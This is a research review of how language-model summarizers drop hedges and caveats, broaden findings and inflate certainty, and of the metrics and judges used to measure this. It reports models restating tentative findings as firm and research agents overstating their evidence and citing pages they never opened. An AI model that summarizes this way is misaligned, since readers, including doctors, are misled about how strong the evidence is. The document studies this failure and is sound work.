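# Whether language-model summarizers drop hedges and caveats as human intermediaries do

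## Hedges, caveats and how their loss is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, summarize research papers, medical notes and news for people who will often read nothing else on the matter. A summary has to leave things out, and it can leave out the words an author uses to limit a claim. Readers who don't see those words will think the claim is firmer or broader than the author meant. Press officers and journalists also drop these words when they report research, and researchers studying language models use some data and methods from studies of science news.

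Take an invented sentence:

> Drug A may reduce migraine attacks in adults under 65, although the trial enrolled only 40 people.

"May" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as less than certain. "In adults under 65" is a scope qualifier, wording that limits whom, when or what a claim covers. The clause about the 40 people is a caveat, a separate statement that limits the claim. A note on a conflicting result would also be a caveat. "Qualifier" covers all three. A summarizer can get the sentence wrong in four ways.

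| Fault | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Hedge removed | Drug A reduces migraine attacks in adults under 65, although the trial enrolled only 40 people. |
| Scope widened | Drug A may reduce migraine attacks, although the trial enrolled only 40 people. |
| Caveat omitted | Drug A may reduce migraine attacks in adults under 65. |
| Whole claim omitted | Researchers tested Drug A in a trial of 40 adults under 65. |

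Removing the hedge is certainty inflation, which means stating a claim with more confidence than the source did. Changing "reduces" to "may reduce" would be certainty deflation, and certainty distortion covers both. Widening the scope produces an overgeneralization, a claim that covers more people, cases or times than the source's claim does. Removing the hedge, the scope qualifier and the caveat leaves "Drug A reduces migraine attacks". This is a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, so it doesn't specify which patients benefit or how many. Omitting the whole claim doesn't mislead readers about the strength of the evidence, but a doctor who could have used the tentative result won't learn of it.

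The faults can also accumulate. In a summary chain, each text is based on the one before it and not on the original, so the second summary cannot recover a "may" that the first one dropped. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, build such chains. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents, called sub-agents, and collects their reports. A hand-off is the point at which one agent passes its result to another, as text or data. When an agent's working history grows too long, it may also go through compaction, which replaces the history with a short summary that the agent continues from.

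### Why a factual check can miss the loss

Developers commonly test summaries for factual consistency by checking whether the source supports each statement in the summary. This check does not look for what the summary omits, so a summary that leaves out only the caveat passes easily. For example, the source supports every word of "Drug A may reduce migraine attacks in adults under 65". Summaries that drop the hedge or the age limit ought to fail a strict check, since "may reduce" does not imply "reduces". But they name the right drug, outcome and direction of effect, so a checker that looks for wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed relations will find none.

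In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize and simplify clinical documents, then compared the output with the source using BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Scores were between 82% and 86.5% in every condition, even when the models kept the original degree of doubt for fewer than half of the findings they mentioned. BERTScore measures similarity, not factual support, so these scores don't show whether measures of factual support would also miss the lost hedges.

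Metrics built to check factual accuracy also have problems. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) compared corrections of real factual errors with GPT-4 rewrites that did not change the facts. Scores from one metric, QuestEval, did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that every metric's scores shifted to some degree under rewrites that preserved meaning, and that AlignScore's dropped sharply on paraphrased legal text. These tests were not about hedges, but a metric whose score changes when a sentence is merely reworded is poorly suited to detecting the loss of a single "may".

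A faithfulness check can detect lost hedges and caveats if it includes questions about them. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write thirty questions for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Some concern wrong figures and misattributed opinions. Others concern whether the summary drops hedges such as "may" and "suggests", exaggerates the scope of a finding, or leaves out a limitation that changes how one should read it. The judging model answers each question with a number from 1 to 10, and a small trained network combines the numbers into a single verdict on whether the summary is faithful, so a user can't tell from the verdict alone whether the summary lost a hedge or got a date wrong.

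### Certainty, truth and calibration

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expressed certainty from factuality (whether a claim is true) and from calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

"Drug A reduces migraine attacks" is a wrong summary of the 40-person trial even if larger trials later show that it is true, because the trial did not justify that claim and the trial's author did not make it.

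A model is well calibrated if the answers it marks "probably" are right about as often as that word suggests. But hedges in a source text express the doubt of the source's author, and even a model that is perfectly calibrated about its own answers could drop them from a summary. Measuring this loss means checking whether the summary states a claim as firmly as the source did. A summary of a claim about a drug can therefore be scored without knowing whether the drug works.

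### Counting hedge words

The easiest method is to count hedges from a fixed list before and after summarizing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) did this for transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, using a hand-sorted list of formal and conversational hedges. Summarizing added formal hedges but removed a larger number of conversational ones. A single total would have shown only that hedging fell, although much of the fall was in the hesitations of ordinary speech, which may have little to do with the strength of the evidence.

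A list of hedge words also misses doubt expressed in other words. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, had trained annotators rate how certain scientific findings sounded. The number of hedges in a finding correlated only moderately with the rating (r = 0.55, which leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained). Their example is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses doubt but contains no word on the list. A simple regression fitted to the frequencies of the hedge words failed to predict the ratings of new findings (r = −0.02).

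A hedge count also doesn't measure how strong each hedge is. "Possibly" and "probably" each count as one, so a rewrite that replaces "possibly" with "probably" strengthens the claim without changing the total.

A language model can replace the list of hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) is about a model's confidence in its own answers, but its method for finding hedges would work on any text. The prompt gives a model worked examples and asks it to extract the hedging phrase from each new sentence. The examples include phrases that few lists would contain, such as "is what comes to mind". For "As of 2022, the answer was no", the correct extraction is nothing. The sentence has no hedge, but "as of 2022" limits when the claim holds, so a summary that omits it loses a scope qualifier without changing the hedge count.

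Counts of uncertainty markers are more useful for describing a body of text than for scoring a rewrite. Belem and colleagues, for example, found 4.84 markers per 100 words in their sentences from chest X-ray reports and 1.54 in their sentences from scientific papers.

### Scoring one text at a time

Pei and Jurgens also trained a classifier, a small language model, on their annotators' ratings. It gives a certainty score to one sentence at a time, and its scores correlated at 0.63 with the human ratings. They also found that doubt about whether something will happen at all, or about what people should do, sharply lowered the overall certainty rating, while doubt about an exact number hardly affected it.

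Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, built a second classifier from 1,600 findings, half from papers and half from the news stories and tweets that reported those papers. Crowdworkers rated certainty separately from causality, generality and sensationalism. Separate ratings were needed because a retelling can express less certainty while making a broader and more causal claim. For example, one paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting and unhealthy weight control in adolescents. The retelling changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and turned the correlation into a cause, but it also added "could".

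To find a loss with a classifier of this kind, researchers score the source and the rewrite separately and compute the difference. Belem and colleagues tested this method on 400 scientific findings. They had two large models edit each finding as lightly as possible to make it sound less certain than the original, equally certain or more certain. They tried the classifier of Pei and Jurgens and retrained that of Wührl and colleagues, whose original was not public. Both could detect the weakened sentences, but neither reliably detected the strengthened ones. The retrained classifier's median change was −1.03 for the weakened sentences and 0.04 for the strengthened ones, on a scale from −2 to 2.

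The scores had saturated near the top of the scale. One finding that "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease scored 0.997 out of 1, and replacing "suggested" with "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999. Saturation hides certainty inflation but leaves deflation visible, which is a problem when studying whether summarizers drop hedges. A newer language model did no better when Belem and colleagues asked it for an absolute score between 0 and 1. It often gave the original and the edited sentence the same number.

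### Comparing source and rewrite

Belem and colleagues therefore work with pairs. Write $x_o$ for the original text, $x_M$ for the model's rewrite of it, and $c(x)$ for the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The certainty difference is

$$\delta(x_o, x_M) = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive value means inflation, a negative value deflation, and zero means that the rewrite preserved the certainty of the source. For a dataset $D$ of such pairs, the distortion rate is the share of pairs with any change at all:

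$$CD(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x_o, x_M) \in D} \mathbf{1}\{\delta(x_o, x_M) \neq 0\}$$

$\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing the condition with $\delta > 0$ gives the upward part, $CD_\uparrow$, and replacing it with $\delta < 0$ gives the downward part, $CD_\downarrow$. The two parts add up to the whole rate.

Take ten invented pairs, of which three go up, one goes down and six stay as they were:

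$$CD = \tfrac{4}{10} = 40\%, \qquad CD_\uparrow = \tfrac{3}{10} = 30\%, \qquad CD_\downarrow = \tfrac{1}{10} = 10\%$$

Inflation is three times as common as deflation here. If two pairs had gone up and two down, the distortion rate would still be 40%, but reading all ten rewrites would not push someone towards overconfidence overall. Someone who read only one of the four distorted rewrites would still misjudge the evidence.

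Because $c(x)$ cannot be observed, a language model, gpt-5.4-mini, compares the two texts and estimates the difference directly. It receives them as Text A and Text B, with no sign of which is the source, writes out its reasoning, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If the two answers agree on direction but not on strength, the weaker one is used. If they contradict each other on direction, the pair counts as a tie. The final score runs from −2 to 2 and is positive when the rewrite is the more certain text.

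The distortion rate does not reflect the size of that score. Suppose the three rising pairs above scored 2, 1 and 1 and the falling pair −1. All four count towards the 40%, but a stricter rule that counts only the "clearly" answers would lower the rate to 10%. Belem and colleagues tried such a rule on scientific findings that models had rewritten as news, and the rates fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Most of the shifts counted in the headline rate are therefore slight. Four of the five models still tilted towards inflation under the stricter rule.

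The comparison also covers less than the opening example might suggest. The judge decides which text states its main finding more confidently, and deleting "in adults under 65" may not change that decision. To measure scope, Wührl and colleagues separately asked their raters which of the two findings was more general.

### Following each hedge with its claim

A clinical document may mention a dozen conditions, some of them ruled out, some likely and some still waiting for a test. One certainty score for the whole document would blur them together. Du and colleagues instead built a benchmark in which the unit is a pair: a cue, such as "cannot be excluded", and its target, such as "pulmonary embolism". It has 1,200 clinical documents and 9,184 pairs on five levels:

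1. certain absent ("no evidence of")
2. probable ("likely")
3. possible ("may represent")
4. indeterminate ("unclear")
5. non-asserted, for something the doctor only means to check ("rule out")

Let $S$ be the pairs in the source and $S_+$ those whose target still appears somewhere in the model's output. The main rates are these:

- **Claim retained:** $|S_+| / |S|$, the share of source pairs whose target the output mentions at all, with whatever degree of certainty.
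- **Uncertainty level retained:** the share of $S_+$ that keeps the level it had in the source.
- **Rewritten as definite:** the share of $S_+$ in which the cue has gone and the target stands as a plain assertion, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia".

Two smaller rates cover a partial shift towards certainty and over-hedging, which is a shift away from it.

Suppose a note has ten pairs and the summary mentions six of the targets. Three keep their level, two become plain assertions and one moves from possible to probable. The claim-retained rate is 60% (six of ten), the level-retained rate is 50% (three of six) and the rewritten-as-definite rate is 33% (two of six). Only three of the ten original findings keep their original level of doubt. Because the level-retained rate covers only the findings the summary mentions, a model could raise it by leaving out those that are hard to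 phrase.

A retained finding must keep its level of certainty, lose its cue, move part of the way towards certainty or move away from it, so the shares of findings in these four groups should add up to 100%. Du and colleagues report shares that add up to between 84% and 93%, depending on the model and the task, and they do not explain the shortfall.

### How far the instruments can be trusted

People disagree a good deal about how certain a sentence sounds. Belem and colleagues had 129 people each compare the source and rewrite in twenty pairs from a set of 240. Their agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, even though each person had passed a screening test by picking the majority's answer on at least four of five examples. The crowdworkers who rated certainty for Wührl and colleagues agreed no better, averaging 0.20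 on Cohen's kappa, a related measure.

Training seems to help. Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 after an hour of instruction and several rounds of practice and discussion. But they were also rating single sentences chosen to vary in how much they hedged, which is probably easier than telling a source from its close paraphrase.

With raters this noisy, the fair test for an automatic judge is whether it tracks their consensus as well as a single rater does. For each rater, Belem and colleagues averaged the other raters' answers and measured agreement with that average using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rater scored 0.34 and the judge 0.47. The best of the older classifiers scored 0.16 lower than the judge.

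That is good support for using the judge in place of one person picked at random. It is weaker support for trusting any single verdict, because with a correlation of 0.47 the judge still disagrees with the consensus on many pairs. Rates over several hundred pairs should be more reliable if the judge's errors are not mostly in one direction, but there is little evidence on whether they are.

The available evidence comes from the edited findings described above, which Belem and colleagues gave to an earlier version of the judge that could answer only A, B or tie. It rated 99 of 100 weakened sentences as less certain and 91 of 100 strengthened ones as more certain. On 100 pairs that were meant to be equal, it found 9 increases, 4 decreases and 62 ties, and gave inconsistent answers on the other 25. Thirteen false alarms are too few to establish that the judge favours increases. Some may be real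 differences, because language models also wrote the "equal" versions, and three of the paper's authors agreed only weakly (kappa 0.22) when they labelled a sample of those pairs. False alarms at that rate could not produce the distortion rates of 37.5% and more that the paper reports for scientific text. But the lowest rate in its main results, 12.5% for one model that simplified radiology sentences, is close to the false-alarm rate and therefore hard to distinguish from noise.

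A more general reason to be careful with model judges is that they may favour one answer regardless of the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no inferences from words like "might" and "probably", and most of them favoured one answer whatever the inference was. Judging each pair of texts in both orders protects against a preference for A or B. On scientific text, the two verdicts contradicted each other on 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. Belem and colleagues had a stronger model arbitrate these cases. It judged half of them to be ties, which fits the rule of counting contradictory verdicts as ties. On about a third, its own verdicts were contradictory.

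For whole documents, the judge must first match each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compare the two. Belem and colleagues checked the medical version of this procedure on 160 constructed pairs, which they had also used to refine the prompt, and they had no such pairs for academic abstracts. They call their document-level results initial evidence, which seems right.

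The clinical benchmark has a different weakness, the accuracy of its hand-written rules. Du and colleagues used these rules to extract its pairs so that language models would not be used to evaluate language-model output. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of 891 pairs from 90 documents correct, with moderate agreement (kappa 0.61). Nearly one label in five therefore has the wrong cue or the wrong target. The review covered only extraction from the source documents, and the paper reports no similar check on how the rules scored the models' output.

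The cue lists are also inconsistent. "Possible" and "could be" appear under both level 3 and level 5 in the full list, and "suspicious for" counts as probable in one table and as possible in another. These inconsistencies make small shifts between neighbouring levels hard to interpret, but they matter less when a cue is lost completely.

Negation is the larger worry. Level 1 covers plain denial rather than uncertainty, and it accounts for 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs, or 35%. If Du and colleagues scored the output with the same lists, the rules could count a patient-friendly sentence like "the scan did not show pneumonia" as an assertion that the patient has pneumonia, because it contains the target and none of the listed cues. They do not describe the scoring in enough detail to tell whether this happens, and they report their rates for all five levels together, so a reader cannot exclude the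 negations.

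## Findings stated more broadly than the study allows

A summary can keep every hedge in its source and still broaden the claim. In one trial, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine did. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in its summary of the abstract that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. It added the hedge "suggest" but turned a result about the trial's participants into a claim about coffee drinking in general.

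Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected this summary and 4,899 others from ten models (*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*). Four were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The six newer ones, which they tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

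Most of the summaries (4,300) were of abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and two behavioural science journals. They used three prompts for the abstracts: a plain request for a summary, one with an instruction to work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The other 600 summaries were of 100 full articles reporting clinical studies in the same medical journals, and only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote those.

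Two researchers then coded every source and summary for three kinds of broad claim. A third, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them and agreed closely (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders agreed much more than people who rate certainty do, probably because much of the coding depends on grammar.

### The three changes

A summary can turn a specific claim into a generic one. An abstract reported that among patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than the drug enoxaparin did. LLaMA 3.3 left out the osteoarthritis and the 90 days, and wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations.

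Changing the past tense to the present, as in the coffee summary, also counts as broadening a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee reason that "did not increase" refers to the people in the study, while "does not increase" extends the result to people now.

The last kind of change turns a description into a recommendation. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", meaning for people who already have the disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for patients with cardiovascular disease. This is a small change, since the original was already close to advice. Such changes were also rare, as none of the four older models added a recommendation to more than 10 of the 200 abstracts.

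A text with at least one of these broad claims counts as generalized, and any other text counts as restricted. Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralization in two ways. The overall figure is the number of generalized summaries minus the number of generalized originals. The specific figure is the number of restricted originals that received a generalized summary. For ChatGPT-4o, with the plain prompt and the 100 medical abstracts, 20 originals and 65 summaries were generalized. The model broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 generalized ones, so the two figures fit together:

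$$65 - 20 = 45 = 48 - 3$$

Neither figure measures how much broader a claim became, or whether the evidence supports the broader version. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity, compared with no surgery. DeepSeek kept the population, the comparison and the word "associated", but changed "was" to "is", which counts as an overgeneralization. LLaMA 3.3's claim that the diabetes drug dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes counts as one too. The abstract had reported only that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. The dulaglutide sentence could lead a doctor to make a bad decision, which the surgery sentence is very unlikely to do.

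The coding can also miss the most serious part of a change. Another abstract reported that, in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned a correlation into a cause, which is more serious.

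### Results by model

All ten models summarized the 100 medical abstracts with the plain prompt, so those summaries allow the most direct comparison. The table shows how many texts out of 100 have a generalized conclusion. The last column covers the models that received all three prompts.

| Text | Plain prompt | Range over the three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 34–46 |
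| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50–56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 65–80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76–93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24–39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 46–87 |

The paper's best-known figure is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These are overall figures, calculated by subtracting the 20 generalized originals from the number of generalized summaries. The low end is DeepSeek with the plain prompt (46 − 20), and the high end is LLaMA 3.3 with the prompt that asked for accuracy (93 − 20). The range understates the problem in one respect, because only 80 of the abstracts were restricted and so could be broadened. With the plain prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of those 80, ChatGPT-4o 48 and DeepSeek 29.

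Peters and Chin-Yee also fitted a regression that accounts for prompt, temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) and repeated tests. Across all the models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in a summary as in an abstract. For LLaMA 3.3 the odds were 39 times as high, but the share of texts with a generalized conclusion was only about four and a half times as high (89% compared with 20%). The two ratios differ because odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so they climb steeply as the chance nears 100%. For the full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles, and nearly five times as high as in expert-written summaries.

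GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Only Claude 2 showed no increase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the 80 restricted abstracts, and its total of 40 is one below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee list among the models that did overgeneralize. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Peters and Chin-Yee had set the threshold at 0.025 after correcting for multiple tests, so by that standard ChatGPT-4.5 did not differ significantly from the abstracts either.

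Almost all of the increase comes from medicine. In the science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so a model could broaden only 12. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's figure was 33 for all 200 abstracts and 30 for the medical ones alone. The six newer models summarized only medical texts. The study therefore provides good evidence about summaries of carefully worded clinical research, but very little about other fields.

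The totals also depend more on tense than the three-part scheme suggests. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the changes down by type, and the number of broadened abstracts equals the number of past-to-present changes for every model and prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 abstracts and moved 41 from past to present. The likely reason is that generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations usually are, so a text with either already has a present-tense claim. The paper has no such breakdown for the newer models, but it used the same definitions. If the pattern holds for them too, the headline rates are in effect rates of tense change. Many of those summaries also contained new generics (GPT-4 Turbo introduced them in 51 of the 200), but the rates would be the same without them.

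### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse. The LLaMA comparison is the cleanest, because Peters and Chin-Yee ran both versions through the developers' interface at the same temperature. The count rose from 51 to 89. Claude's rose from 19 to 31 to 40. OpenAI's rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5.

The trend from older to newer models is clear only for LLaMA. The newer OpenAI and Claude models were tested through the ordinary chat websites, where companies add instructions and settings that users can't see, while the older models' figures in the table come from the developers' interface. With the plain prompt, four of the six newer models also scored lower than both GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

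All ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the full design on their successors. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and one article can't show much about how often models overgeneralize. Belem and colleagues tested some later models, but for changes in certainty rather than overgeneralization.

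The closest large test of recent models concerns a harder task. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

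On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models did best in the 2025 study but much worse than OpenAI's here. The tasks differ too much to rank models across the two studies, but a model family's good result in one is a poor predictor of its result in the other.

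These percentages cover more than scope. Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns but don't report how common each one was. One is "scope expansion", in which an agent takes a result from one setting and states it without that setting's limits. The judge may also be too strict. A human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more.

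The agents also often cited sources they had not opened. Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search results, so the qualifiers it left out may never have been in the text it received. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 51%. This condition is closer to ordinary summarizing, and the result suggests that a 2026 model can still overstate the conclusions of documents it has been given in full.

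A press release and a news article about the 2025 results left out some of their limits. Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the conclusions were accurate, and the 73% figure comes from one model with one prompt. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used 600 summaries, none of them from Llama.

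Researchers who evaluate AI also state their findings too broadly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in that field generalize from results about particular models to AI as a whole. The claim "Chatbots overgeneralize science" would be an example if it were based only on the 2025 study.

### How readers interpret a generic

The main objection to counting a generic as an error is that generics are not universal statements. A single caesarean refutes "all women give birth vaginally", but the generic "women give birth vaginally" tolerates exceptions, as Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists how much generics vary. "Squares have four sides" has no exceptions, while "birds fly" holds for most birds, "ducks lay eggs" only for a subclass of ducks,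 and "pit bulls attack children" for very few pit bulls. If readers take "statins reduce heart attacks" to mean that statins often do so in the patients who need them, a summary that uses the generic may do little harm.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* by questioning 432 people. Of these, 192 were laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 had graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

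Each participant read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medical journals. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Participants saw six conclusions in each form and rated every conclusion from 1 to 5 on how widely the finding applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how much impact it would have on them, such as whether they would share it or read more.

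Across all participants, the past-tense versions were rated 0.36 lower than the generics on how widely the finding applied, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. The groups also interpreted the same generics differently, and the table shows how far each group's ratings of them were from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
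| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

This meets the objection only partly. In a separate analysis, psychologists' average rating of how widely a generic applied was 3.0 for psychological findings and 3.3 for biomedical ones. Adding the difference of 0.32 puts laypeople at roughly 3.5, well short of "all people". So readers generally did not take generics as universal, but they did read them as broader than the restricted versions, and laypeople read them more broadly than researchers in the field did. A scientist might accept "statins reduce the risk" as a fair summary without realizing how much more widely other readers will apply it.

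The models' ratings are harder to use. Fifty runs of ChatGPT-5 are repeated measurements of one system. A high rating for a generic is also not evidence that the model will write one when it summarizes. The scale fits some items poorly, because "all people" makes little sense for a conclusion about a vaccine in newborn infants. Peters and colleagues concede that a rating may reflect how broad a sentence sounds rather than a belief that the finding applies that widely.

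### Does a change of tense matter?

If the 2025 totals mostly reflect tense, their importance depends largely on whether readers notice it, and the evidence that laypeople do is weak. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, readers rated generic health headlines as slightly more generalizable than headlines with the word "some", but no more generalizable than headlines in the past tense. Peters and colleagues did find lower ratings for the past tense than for generics, but the difference was 0.49 points larger among psychologists than among laypeople, and 0.24 points larger among biomedical researchers. The average difference of 0.36 is therefore probably larger than the difference among laypeople. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that asking authors to use the past tense may not stop the public from overgeneralizing.

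A summary that only changes "was" to "is" probably misleads few general readers, though doctors and scientists may well notice the difference. Dropping an explicit limit, such as "some patients" or "over 26 weeks", seems more likely to matter to everyone. The 2025 study includes many such omissions, but its totals count them together with simple changes of tense.

### What a summary is for

Grawitch argues more broadly that measuring summaries against abstracts makes ordinary interpretation look like error. Abstracts are short and defensively worded, while authors routinely go much further in their discussion sections, where they explain what the results might mean. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims can be warranted and can make science more accessible, and that they did not judge which ones were warranted. But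 they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims that are in it.

Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. But the study used only one model and a small set of journals from one publisher.

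## Tentative claims restated as firm ones

One scientific paper suggested that the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" the first time. When Belem and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to paraphrase the sentence, it wrote "is strongest". The paraphrase drops the author's uncertainty, but a check for overgeneralization would not catch this because the claim still covers the same people and event.

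Belem and colleagues measured how often a model turns tentative claims into firm ones when it rewrites a text once. They tested five models, most of them small and cheap, on 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Each model paraphrased every finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. It paraphrased every X-ray sentence and also put it into simpler language.

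### Changes in single sentences

The table gives the percentage of rewrites that came out either more certain or less certain than the source.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
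| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

All five models changed the certainty of claims more often when they wrote news, and Claude's rate rose the most, by almost 27 percentage points. Claude and Gemini tended to use science journalism phrases. One paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate, and Claude wrote that "scientists have discovered" this. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's verbs, and its rate rose by only 7 points.

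Belem and colleagues' prompt for the scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, although they describe paraphrasing as a task that gives a model little reason to alter the content. A model that follows this instruction has to replace "may" or "suggests", and few substitutes are exactly as strong. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such rule, and the prompt for simplifying them asked the models to preserve all clinical information. The instructions, as well as the subject, may therefore have contributed to the lower X-ray rates.

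The X-ray sentences are also an unusual sample. Belem and colleagues chose half of them because a classifier rated them as uncertain. Most sentences in these reports are confident descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", so an ordinary report has proportionally fewer hedges for a summarizer to drop.

A rewrite that adds certainty can also change the meaning in a more important way. In one report, the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", which a model rewrote as "The heart is a normal size". The judge gave the rewrite the highest possible score for added certainty, but the missing "appears" probably matters less than the missing "top", which placed the heart at the upper end of the normal range.

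### More inflation than deflation, with exceptions

The next table shows each model's ratio of increases in certainty to decreases, averaged across its two tasks. A ratio above 1 means the model increased certainty more often than it decreased it.

| Model | Scientific findings | X-ray sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
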